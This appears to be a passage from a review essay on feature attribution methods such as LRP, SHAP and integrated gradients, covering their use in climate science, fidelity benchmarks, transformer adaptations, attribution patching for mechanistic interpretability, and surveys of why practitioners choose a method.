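Conventional maps of the signal-to-noise ratio highlight several of the same regions. This makes the results plausible, but it doesn't test whether LRP described the network correctly. The team also chose the training settings partly because those settings gave interpretable patterns, so the maps are tidy partly because of that choice. Barnes and colleagues warn that a region's relevance can fall just because another region has become more useful, even if its own climate signal is as strong as before.

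### Why the method suited the field

LRP produces one map per prediction, on the same grid as the data. Climate researchers could lay these maps over a temperature map, average them over a decade or compare those of two events. Meteorologists had previously used backward optimization, which adjusts a blank input step by step until the network is as confident as possible in a chosen class. This yields a single pattern per class, which would blend the two types of El Niño. A map of regression coefficients has the same limitation.

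Toms and colleagues proposed that the explanation could itself be the scientific result, whereas most users of attribution methods want to check a model. In *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2020), Barnes, Toms and colleagues called the relevant regions "by far the most important product" of their work, and contrasted this with the use of LRP for debugging in computer science.

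Their network used sea-surface temperatures to predict whether Seattle would be warmer or colder than average three months later. It was right in 62% of the test cases. Among the 10% of forecasts in which it was most confident, only about 17 in total, it was right in 82%. For confident and correct forecasts, the average LRP map highlighted the El Niño region. Some individual maps highlighted other areas instead, such as a small part of the eastern Pacific farther north. The team noted that such maps show where predictability comes from but don't establish a cause.

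LRP was also practical for climate scientists because the iNNvestigate toolbox was already available, and small networks were often accurate enough for climate problems, so users had few layers to choose rules for. These early papers compared LRP with backward optimization, regression or gradient saliency, but not with integrated gradients or SHAP. They give good reasons to want a map of contributions for each prediction, but several other methods could also have supplied one.

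### Spread beyond the first group

Barnes and her co-workers went on to use attribution methods to examine the causes of climate change, compare climate models and study links between weather in distant regions. Other groups also used these methods. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes uses of LRP to study air pollution, river flow and the movement of Arctic sea ice. It also describes SHAP as widely used in Earth science.

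LRP is less prominent in remote sensing, the study of the Earth through satellite and aircraft images. Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Black-Box*, searched three literature databases, with data up to October 2023. Their overview lists LRP among many other methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion and permutation importance. At that time, about 70 papers applied machine learning to remote sensing for every one that also tried to explain the models.

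### Circles and squares

By 2021 the Colorado State group had begun to test the attribution methods it was using. Experts usually judged an explanation by whether it made physical sense, but that doesn't show that it reflects how the network made its prediction. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff therefore built a task for which they could define the true attributions in advance, described in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022).

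They generated 500,000 images of 65 by 65 pixels, each containing circular and square frames of random size and position. A convolutional network had to decide which shape covered more area, and it was right for more than 99% of the test images. The correct answer depends on the sign of

$$Y = \sum_i C_i, \qquad C_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if pixel } i \text{ is in a square frame} \\ -1 & \text{if it is in a circular frame} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

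The team used a blank image as the baseline and took $C_i$ as the true attribution of pixel $i$ to the class "more square than circle", reversing the signs for the other class. They then correlated each method's map with these true attributions.

| Method | Correlation with the true attributions |
|---|---|
| Composite LRP (basic rule in fully connected layers, alpha-beta (1, 0) in convolutional layers) | 0.8 to 0.9 |
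| Composite LRP with the flat rule in the lowest layers | About 0.7 |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP, integrated gradients, Deep SHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Alpha-beta (1, 0), deep Taylor decomposition | 0.1 to 0.2 |

These figures come from a few example images. Mamalakis and colleagues report that over many images, composite LRP also ranked first and alpha-beta (1, 0) last, but they did not publish those numbers.

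The alpha-beta rule did badly because it gave circles and squares the same sign, although one counts for the decision and the other against it. Toms and colleagues had used a rule of this kind, as had Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn. This doesn't invalidate their maps, since Toms and colleagues only wanted to see what raised the network's confidence. But a reader can't tell from such a map whether a highlighted region supported the prediction or opposed it.

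The "true" attributions also depend partly on how they are defined. A single bright pixel is neither a circle nor a square, so its contribution depends on its neighbors, and dividing a frame's area equally among its pixels is only one reasonable way to assign contributions. The network may also have learned a shortcut that gives the right answer without measuring the areas.

The ranking changed when the team repeated Kindermans and colleagues' shift test, subtracting 1 from every pixel, which gave the frames the value 0. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros and most LRP rules then assigned no relevance to the interior of the frames and marked only their outlines. The attributions from Deep SHAP and LRP with the flat rule hardly changed. This matters for climate data because an anomaly of zero means average conditions, and an average temperature in one region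 can be informative when the rest of the world is unusually warm.

Mamalakis and colleagues concluded that no method is best for every task and network. The group's earlier benchmark, on a fully connected network, had favored gradient times input, integrated gradients and basic LRP. But on a deeper network that counted atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air), those three methods gave maps too noisy to read.

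The best explanation also depends on the baseline, as the group showed in 2023 with a network that computed the global average temperature from a map. According to Higgs and colleagues, a baseline of 0°C produced attributions that covered the tropics and subtropics, because these are the warmest regions. With the average of 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, the attributions highlighted the land and the mid-latitude oceans, the regions that made 2022 warmer than the preindustrial climate.

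### Scoring methods on the decade task

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, doubted that a true explanation exists to compare with. They returned to the task of guessing the decade, with 40 simulations from one climate model, and scored the methods on five properties. A score of 0 means no better than a random map, and 1 is perfect. For a fully connected network, they found:

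| Property | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Small changes to the input barely change the map | All methods similar, 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Faithfulness | Changing the highest-ranked points changes the prediction | Gradient times input, integrated gradients and basic LRP best, up to about 0.6 |
| Complexity | A few points hold most of the attribution | Contribution methods somewhat better than sensitivity methods |
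| Localization | The highest values fall in an expected region, here the North Atlantic | All low, alpha-beta (1, 0) best |
| Randomization | The map changes when the weights or the class change | Gradient and its averaged variants best on weights, alpha-beta (1, 0) worst overall |

No method is best overall, so the team advises researchers to decide first which properties they need. For this network they chose basic LRP, which anyone can compute as gradient times input without LRP software. They also suggest adding SmoothGrad, because basic LRP responds less to changes in the weights.

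For a convolutional network, composite LRP was the most robust method but less faithful than basic LRP. This seems to contradict the experiment with circles and squares, but the two experiments measured different things. Mamalakis and colleagues compared maps with a pattern of solid shapes, which favors smooth maps. Bommer and colleagues altered grid points and checked whether the predicted decade changed. Bommer worked at the Technical University of Berlin, one of the places where LRP began, but the faithfulness result counts against composite LRP, the version that LRP's inventors recommend.

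### A test against known physics

Neither experiment tested the idea behind the climate studies, that an accurate network's explanations reveal something about the physics. Higgs and colleagues did so with a system whose equations are known exactly. Edward Lorenz published it in 1963 as a simplified model of convection, and it became the standard example of chaos:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z.$$

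They trained a network to predict the three variables a quarter of a time unit ahead, which it did almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.9999$). They also calculated from the equations alone how much each predicted variable changes when a starting value changes. They put these physical derivatives into the formulas of three attribution methods to produce three reference explanations that did not depend on the network.

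| Reference computed from the equations | Methods it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| The derivative | Plain gradient |
| Starting value times derivative | Gradient times input, LRP |
| Derivative averaged on a path from the mean state, times the distance from that state | Integrated gradients, exact Shapley values |

Excluding alpha-beta (1, 0), attribution sizes had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only 0.19 to 0.33 when the team compared gradient times input and LRP with the third reference, or integrated gradients and Shapley values with the second. The methods therefore suited different questions. The choice of LRP rule also mattered, since the epsilon and gamma rules had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, compared with 0.68 for alpha-beta (1, 0).

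The more troubling result is that the network's explanations agreed best with the physics where its forecasts were worse. This happened in the region between the two lobes of the system's path, where small errors grow fastest. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly on the lobes, so a network can respond to its inputs in the wrong way and still forecast well there. The link with forecast error is fairly weak, with a rank correlation of 0.23, and a system of three variables is far simpler than the climate. Still, the result weakens the argument that a network's maps are more trustworthy because it predicts better than a regression.

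The plain gradient is the easiest attribution to check in this way, because weather forecasters have computed the derivatives of their physical models for decades. Researchers have recently compared these derivatives with the gradients of AI weather models. For the storm Xynthia, the gradients of one AI model and a physical model both linked the storm's strength to the same narrow band of moist air. In another comparison, Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast was about ten times too sensitive to moisture.

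## Language models and the return of gradient and propagation methods

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A prompt can contain thousands of them, so Shapley values take a lot of computation to estimate. At Štrumbelj and Kononenko's rate of about a thousand samples per feature, with two model runs per sample, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would take two million runs. Even removing each token once would take 1,000 runs. A backward pass takes only a few times as much computation as one run, whatever the length of the prompt. But the older gradient and propagation methods worked badly on transformers, so researchers had to fix them first.

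### Attention and normalization

A transformer's attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query $q_j$ of token $j$ with the key $k_i$ of every token $i$ it can draw on, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values $v_i$:

$$o_j = \sum_i A_{ji} v_i, \qquad A_{ji} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

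where $d$ is the length of a query. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. It is tempting to read the weights $A_{ji}$ as an explanation, but they are the same whichever output one wants to explain, and they leave out the rest of the network.

Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and gradient times input counts such a product twice. For $2 \times 3 = 6$, it gives 6 to each factor, a total of 12. Layer normalization causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides them by their standard deviation, so doubling all of them hardly changes the result. The slope in that direction is therefore almost zero, and this slope is exactly what the attributions of gradient times input add up to. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the share that survives:

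$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, and the two can nearly cancel, which makes the basic LRP rule's scores very large. If the two values are 1,000 and −999, for example, the rule splits a relevance of 1 into scores of 1,000 and −999.

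### Three ways to repair LRP

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early use of LRP on transformers, used the method to rank attention heads. It avoided some of these difficulties because it did not propagate relevance all the way back to the input tokens.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* rescales the relevance wherever two sets of activations are combined, so that the total stays the same and neither part can become extremely large. In the example above, both parts end up with about 0.5, which is stable but hides that one of them was negative. The method then multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient and discards negative results, so the final map can't show evidence against a class. Finally, it averages over the heads and combines the layers by matrix multiplication.

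Ali and colleagues used a simpler fix. They treated the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalization as constants, which makes both operations linear, and then computed gradient times input. In code, this requires adding "detach" in two places. The drawback is that queries and keys get no relevance, so the explanation covers what each token contributed but not why the model attended to it.

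Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, kept the treatment of layer normalization but passed relevance through the attention weights as well. They derived these rules from deep Taylor decomposition:

| Operation | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Weights times values | All relevance goes to the values | Half goes to the weights and half to the values |
| Softmax | Nothing passes through | $R_i = x_i\,(R'_i - s_i \sum_k R'_k)$ |
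| Layer normalization | Divisor treated as a constant | Same in effect |

Here $x_i$ is a score before the softmax, $s_i$ is the resulting weight, and $R'_i$ is the relevance that this weight received. The equal split for products is also the Shapley value with a baseline of zero.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores of 1.10 and 0, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 2 and −2, the output is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$. With a relevance of 1, the method of Ali and colleagues gives the two values 1.5 and −0.5. AttnLRP gives them 0.75 and −0.25, and gives the two weights the same amounts. The weights' total of 0.5 then goes through the softmax rule:

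$$R_1 = 1.10 \cdot (0.75 - 0.75 \cdot 0.5) \approx 0.41, \qquad R_2 = 0.$$

The remaining 0.09 goes to a bias term, because a softmax outputs positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. AttnLRP then splits the 0.41 equally between the query and the key. Earlier variants passed all the relevance through the softmax, and in one test on a passage about Mount Everest their scores reached $10^{15}$.

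AttnLRP takes about as long as one backward pass, or two forward passes and one backward pass in a version that saves memory. Memory is still its main practical limit. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a 4,096-token prompt, it ran out of memory on a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, while methods that remove tokens one at a time still ran.

### Faithfulness results in 2024

Achtibat and colleagues ran the pixel-removal test on tokens and image patches, once removing the most relevant first and once the least relevant first. Their score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better. They also checked how often the highest-ranked token was part of the annotated answer to a reading question.

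| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, top token in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 | 9.79 | 91% |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 | Too costly | Too costly |
| Method of Ali and colleagues | 2.53 | 7.85 | 50% |
| The same with the gamma rule | 6.06 | Not tested | Not tested |
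| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 | 96% |

AttnLRP came first in all three columns, but the new attention rules explain only part of its lead. On images, nearly all the improvement over Ali and colleagues' method came from LRP's older gamma rule. On LLaMa 2, the attention rules raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and a rule for the gates in the model's other layers accounted for the rest of the lead. Ali and colleagues' method did not cover such gates, so Achtibat and colleagues had to extend it themselves.

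Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, and they tuned the gamma rule with the same kind of removal test that they used for scoring. They ran integrated gradients with 20 steps, although Sundararajan and colleagues had needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The small number of steps may partly explain the low scores for integrated gradients.

### What later tests found

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that AttnLRP's equal split depends on the order of multiplication. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, it assigns the three numbers (6, 6, 12) if the network multiplies the first two first, and (12, 6, 6) if it starts with the last two. Deep SHAP has the same fault. The team also built two small attention networks that computed the same function in different orders, and the correlation between the two networks'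 attributions was 0.79.

They also compared attributions with the effect of removing each token from movie reviews classified by BERT, an older and smaller language model. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for Ali and colleagues' method, which suggests that sending relevance through the softmax made AttnLRP's attributions worse. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. However, removing one token at a time is a questionable standard because, like occlusion, it misses redundant evidence. In the test that removes many tokens in order, AttnLRP was slightly better on short reviews and slightly worse on long ones.

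*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) pointed out that early versions of LRP for transformers had no proper rule for the fully connected layers between the attention layers. In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues noted that existing versions ignored positional encoding, the information about each token's position, and so violated conservation.

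The results from 2026 are more favorable. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports that LRP was the most faithful method on every model tested. These models read gene activity instead of ordinary text, and two of them were built from the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. The test again removed the highest-ranked inputs, in this case genes, so it may share the bias of the 2024 experiments.

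LRP has also become easier to apply. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements attention-aware LRP in one backward pass by multiplying the input by a modified gradient. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes software that applies rules to the individual operations a deep-learning library records, such as additions and multiplications. Users therefore don't have to write rules for each new architecture, a requirement that had held LRP back since 2015.

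### Shapley values for prompts

Shapley methods for language models have to reduce the number of model runs, and one way is to treat groups of tokens as the players. A prompt divided into 10 sentences has only 1,024 subsets, so the Shapley values can be calculated exactly, but they can't show which word in a sentence mattered. Achtibat and colleagues similarly applied Kernel SHAP to 100 regions of each image, using 2,000 samples per explanation.

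Another approach assumes that only a few combinations of tokens interact. Suppose "good" alone raises a review's score by 2, "not" alone has no effect, and "not good" lowers the score by 2. The two words have an interaction of −4. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, which gives "good" $2 - 2 = 0$ and "not" −2. If most interactions are zero, finding the others is enough to calculate every Shapley value. The list of interactions is also more informative than the values, since it shows that "good" affects the score even though its attribution is 0. But the search takes many model runs, and it can fail if the model's output depends on many tokens at once.

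*TokenShapley* (2025) attributes a response to tokens in the prompt using a nearest-neighbor model, which looks up stored passages similar to the current one. Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for this model, so the method doesn't need random sampling. The values explain the language model only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies Shapley values to models that answer questions about images. The players are the tokens of the question and of the image, so the totals for each group indicate how much of an answer comes from the wording alone. The paper discusses Kernel SHAP and FastSHAP. FastSHAP trains a second network to predict the attributions, so each explanation takes little compute, but the network has to be trained first and its predictions have to be checked.

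### Attribution patching

From about 2022, researchers also used gradients to find which internal parts of a language model produce a behavior. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network through its internal computations. The field's standard experiment is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the output.

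Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted version, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The experiment runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the original prompt, and records how far the output moves back toward "Mary". It needs a separate run for every activation, which is too slow for large models.

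Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}},$$

where $a$ is the activation and $P$ is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It takes two forward passes and one backward pass. For every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimated a speedup of 30,000 times. The formula is gradient times input with an activation in place of the input and the other prompt as the baseline, except that Nanda takes the gradient at the baseline. Later papers often swap the roles of the two prompts.

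Nanda recommended using the method to find candidates, which researchers should then test by real patching. The method worked well for the outputs of attention heads but badly for the residual stream, the running sum of every layer's output. False negatives are the worst errors in a search, because nobody goes back to test a part that looks unimportant. In AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that produced many false negatives, and proposed corrections.

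The method still spread quickly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to the connections between components. On average, it recovered known circuits, the subnetworks responsible for a task, better than earlier automated methods that ran the patching experiments one by one. The method is also easy to use, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the calculation in a single line of code.

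### Better estimates

Saturation affects internal activations too, so attribution patching can miss a component that matters. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) adapts integrated gradients to address this, averaging the gradient over blends of the two prompts, usually with five steps. The method blends the prompts at the input, not along each activation's own path, so the proof of completeness doesn't apply to individual components' scores.

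Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the solution from LRP instead. Their method, relevance patching, replaces the gradient in the formula with the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. It needs the same three passes as attribution patching. They tested both methods on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary, and correlated the estimates with real activation patching. Each cell shows attribution patching first and relevance patching second:

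| Part of the model | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753, 0.968 | 0.740, 0.853 | 0.391, 0.769 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.395, 0.569 |
| Outputs of fully connected layers | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.471, 0.622 |

The rise from 0.006 to 0.956 is the most striking result, but not a typical one. On Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, relevance patching was better but still not very accurate. The experiments used none of the special LRP rules for attention weights, so the improvement came mainly from treating parts of layer normalization and the activation functions as constants. In a separate test on the small model Pythia-70M, relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with 10 steps, with less computation.

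Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, kept the gradient and added a second-order term:

$$\Delta \approx g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. They traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Correcting for the curvature of the component alone made the estimates worse. Their correction needs one extra backward pass, and users can apply it only to components whose estimates look unreliable. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B, while integrated gradients would have taken about 25 days of processor time per task on models of that size. The correction relies on smooth functions and, like the second derivatives that Baehrens and colleagues had suggested, would not help with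 the lamp above its cap.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching identifies which components matter but not what they represent. Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so researchers train an additional network to re-express activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a test by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, about 100 features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on matching verbs to subjects, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

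Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, uses such features to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features contribute to one another and to the output for a particular prompt. The method replaces the model's fully connected layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using interpretable features. rakaar explains in *Paper of the Day* that it also fixes the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalization at their values for that prompt. All interactions between features are then linear, so one feature's contribution to another is its activation times a fixed weight. Saturation can't occur in a linear model, and attribution methods that disagree on other models would mostly agree on this one.

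Ali and colleagues had held the same two quantities constant in 2022. Like their method, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the graphs to explain the attention weights as well in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). A graph can also be exact for the replacement model but wrong about the original wherever the two differ. Anthropic tested the method on an 18-layer model and released software for popular open models in May 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only "partially" reveal a model's steps.

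### Old formulas for a different question

These tools arguably continue the older attribution methods. Attribution patching is a form of gradient times input. Its main fault is saturation, which researchers corrected with integrated gradients and LRP. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* explicitly builds on the parallel with input attribution. The research groups also overlap, since the team behind relevance patching included Nanda and researchers from the Technical University of Berlin, where LRP began.

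But the question has changed, and this seems more important than the continuity of the formulas because the answers are now easier to test. Nobody has the true attributions of a photograph's pixels, which is why the faithfulness tests of the previous decade contradicted one another. Attribution patching estimates the result of an experiment that anyone with enough computing time can run. A correlation of 0.006 between the estimate and the result is therefore a clear failure, whatever one thinks of the axioms.

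The answer to the new question still depends on the choice of a second prompt, which is much like the choice of a baseline. Patching with a prompt in which Mary gives the bag shows how the model tracks who gave it, but not how the model predicts that a name should come next, because a name comes next in both prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that attribution patching and its integrated-gradients versions all need a matching corrupted prompt. For a long answer to an open question, there may be no obvious one. Some users also still ask about inputs, such as which passage of a document an answer came from, and AttnLRP and the Shapley methods address that question directly.

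## What users say about why they chose a method

The most direct evidence of why people choose an explanation method comes from a small survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), reported in *Position*. They asked researchers and practitioners to describe a recent project and tick their reasons for choosing the method. About half ticked ease of implementation, about half ticked popularity, and fewer than a third ticked rigorous research.

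### Reasons given by 34 users

Forty-three people replied. Nine had used only models that are interpretable from the start, so the team left them out of its main results. Of the other 34, 24 worked at universities and 6 in industry. Twenty-four people (70.6%) had used feature attribution, the most common type of method, and they named 16 techniques. The paper doesn't list the techniques, so readers can't tell whether SHAP users gave different reasons from Grad-CAM users. The reasons also come from all 34 people, including the 10 who had not used attribution.

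| Reason for choosing the method | 34 users of post hoc methods | 9 users of interpretable models only |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement, or well documented | 18 (52.9%) | 5 |
| Popular | 16 (47.1%) | 4 |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 10 (29.4%) | 6 |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 8 (23.5%) | 3 |

People could tick several answers. Even if the 34 respondents had been a random sample, the true share citing ease could be from about 37% to 69%, and the share citing research from about 17% to 46%. The listed answers left out some likely reasons, such as speed, a colleague's advice or a reviewer's request.

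Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that ease mattered more than rigor in choosing a method. This result suited their argument that the field produces too many methods on weak foundations. But the low figure for rigor is fairly believable, because rigor was the most respectable answer on the list and respondents had little reason to understate it.

Popularity is a harder reason to interpret. Users who cite it may mean that a method is a safe choice, that reviewers will recognize it, or that other people have presumably checked it. Salih and colleagues were unusually open about choosing SHAP and LIME for their study of heart attacks partly by comparing the GitHub stars of 10 methods. They noted that most developers look at stars before using a tool. This habit can make a popular method more popular, whatever the reason for its initial popularity.

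Only 3 of the 34 named compliance with regulations as a goal. The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust, with 20 people each, followed by debugging with 18. Only six respondents came from industry, so the survey can't show how much regulation matters to banks or insurers.

### What researchers publish

The same team examined 617 papers on explainability from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. They date the papers to 2023 and 2024, though their results include ICLR 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. When the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, their answers matched the model's on 22.

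By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% gave a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. An error rate of around 12% hardly affects the first figure but could considerably distort the other two.

The topics differed from what the survey respondents used:

| Topic | Share of 34 users | Share of 617 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 71% | 18% |
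| Concept-based explanations | 29% | 31% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 12% | 19% |
| Data attribution (which training examples mattered) | 9% | 3% |

Concept-based explanations describe a model's behavior through recognizable ideas, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra. Their share is about the same in both columns, so the gap between researchers and users is mostly in attribution methods. Part of that gap is not a concern, because a mature tool can have many users and few new papers, and because the comparison is between a paper's main topic and any method a person used.

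Research interest also shifted toward mechanistic interpretability. Between the two editions of each conference, the share of papers on it rose from 8% to 17% at ICML, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. The share on attribution fell from 18% to 11% at NeurIPS and barely changed at ICML and ICLR.

Only 4 of the 34 respondents had trouble finding ready-made software, while 8 didn't know which method to choose, 9 didn't know how to set its parameters and 15 didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. New methods do little to solve any of these problems, and each one makes the choice a little harder.

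### Which methods people report using

Moshkovitz and colleagues don't name the techniques, so evidence on particular methods has to come from other studies. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in language processing between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. The sample is small and self-selected, and the team recruited partly through its own network, contacting 94 people in all.

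The interviewers asked the experts why they wanted explanations, but not why they had picked a particular method. Most wanted to justify a model's output to users or clients, and some wanted to debug the model. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that SHAP and LIME were common because most of the projects involved classification, which suits both methods, but none of the experts gave this reason. The experts complained about poorly maintained packages and asked for better ones, which fits the survey's finding about ease of implementation.

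*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies that tested explanations on people. It reports that SHAP was the most common method, used in 17 studies, followed by Grad-CAM in 7. Its table of methods lists 23 papers under SHAP, so the exact number is unclear, but SHAP leads either way. SHAP leads partly because more of the studies used tabular data (35) than images (27). In reviews of medical imaging alone, Grad-CAM usually comes first.

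In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) report the highest figure, with 39 of 56 articles (70%) using SHAP. They were studying how scientists use explanations to form new hypotheses. They retrieved 1,151 articles from Scopus, a database of academic literature, used a language model to narrow them to 111 based on their abstracts, and then checked those by hand, which left the 56.

But the team searched for articles that mentioned "explainable artificial intelligence", "interpretable machine learning" or "SHAP", together with the name of a science. A paper that used SHAP could therefore qualify by naming its method, while one that used LRP or Grad-CAM also had to contain one of the general phrases. The list of sciences included geophysics but not climate science, where LRP is popular.

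The effect could be large. If 20 of the 39 SHAP papers had qualified only by that word, removing them would leave 19 out of 36, or 53%. Rawal and colleagues published their lists of articles, so someone could repeat the count without that word. They propose a rival to SHAP, so they have a reason to stress how much science depends on SHAP, but they also say they didn't set out to measure its exact share.

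A search that names no method gives a flatter picture. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected about 5,200 papers up to the end of 2022, mainly with general terms such as "interpretability", "feature importance" and "saliency". The table shows how often the computer-science papers in the collection cited the paper that introduced each method, as a share of their citations to computer science:

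| Method | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| LIME | 1.4% |
| SHAP | 1.0% |
| Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients | 0.6% each |
| LRP | 0.5% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.4% |

LIME is cited more often than SHAP here, and SHAP only about twice as often as LRP. Citations are a poor measure of use, because researchers also cite methods they criticize or just list, and older papers have had more time to be cited. Computer scientists who develop explanation methods also cite many that a hospital or a bank would never run. SHAP is therefore fairly certain to be the most used method outside imaging, but the 70% figure is probably too high for science as a whole.

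### Explanations inside companies

Most of this evidence comes from university researchers, but an earlier study looked at organizations that had put models into service. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organizations. Roughly 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanations. The other 30 or so came from organizations that mostly belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops good practice for AI.

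Feature importance was the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were its most common form. Explanations were used mainly by engineers looking for faults in models they had built, and then by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Organizations rarely showed explanations to the people affected by the decisions, partly because the explanations often clashed with experts' understanding and some kinds were too slow to compute in real time.

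Regulation mattered more here than in the 2026 survey. Data scientists at financial firms described internal audits that every model had to pass before use, and they saw explanations as a way to get through them. The 8.8% figure may therefore reflect the small number of respondents who worked in finance more than the influence of regulation.

Bhatt and colleagues also found a sign that one axiom, completeness, influenced practice. In three of the six uses of feature importance they list, the organization judged explanations by completeness. Those explanations were meant for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators rather than engineers, and numbers that add up to the prediction are presumably easier to present to them. But SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, so it can't explain a choice between the two.

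### Misread plots

Choosing a method for its convenience matters more when people don't understand its output. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists work with two tools and then surveyed 197 more. The tools were the SHAP Python package and one that builds generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature and so can be read directly. The participants tended to trust both tools too much and to misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

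Satisfaction is a weak guide to quality, since someone who misreads a plot can sincerely report that it helped. In the 2026 survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said their method had helped moderately or significantly. By contrast, 11 of the 15 language-processing experts said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. The two results are compatible, because a tool can help without being good enough, but neither shows whether people drew correct conclusions from their tools.

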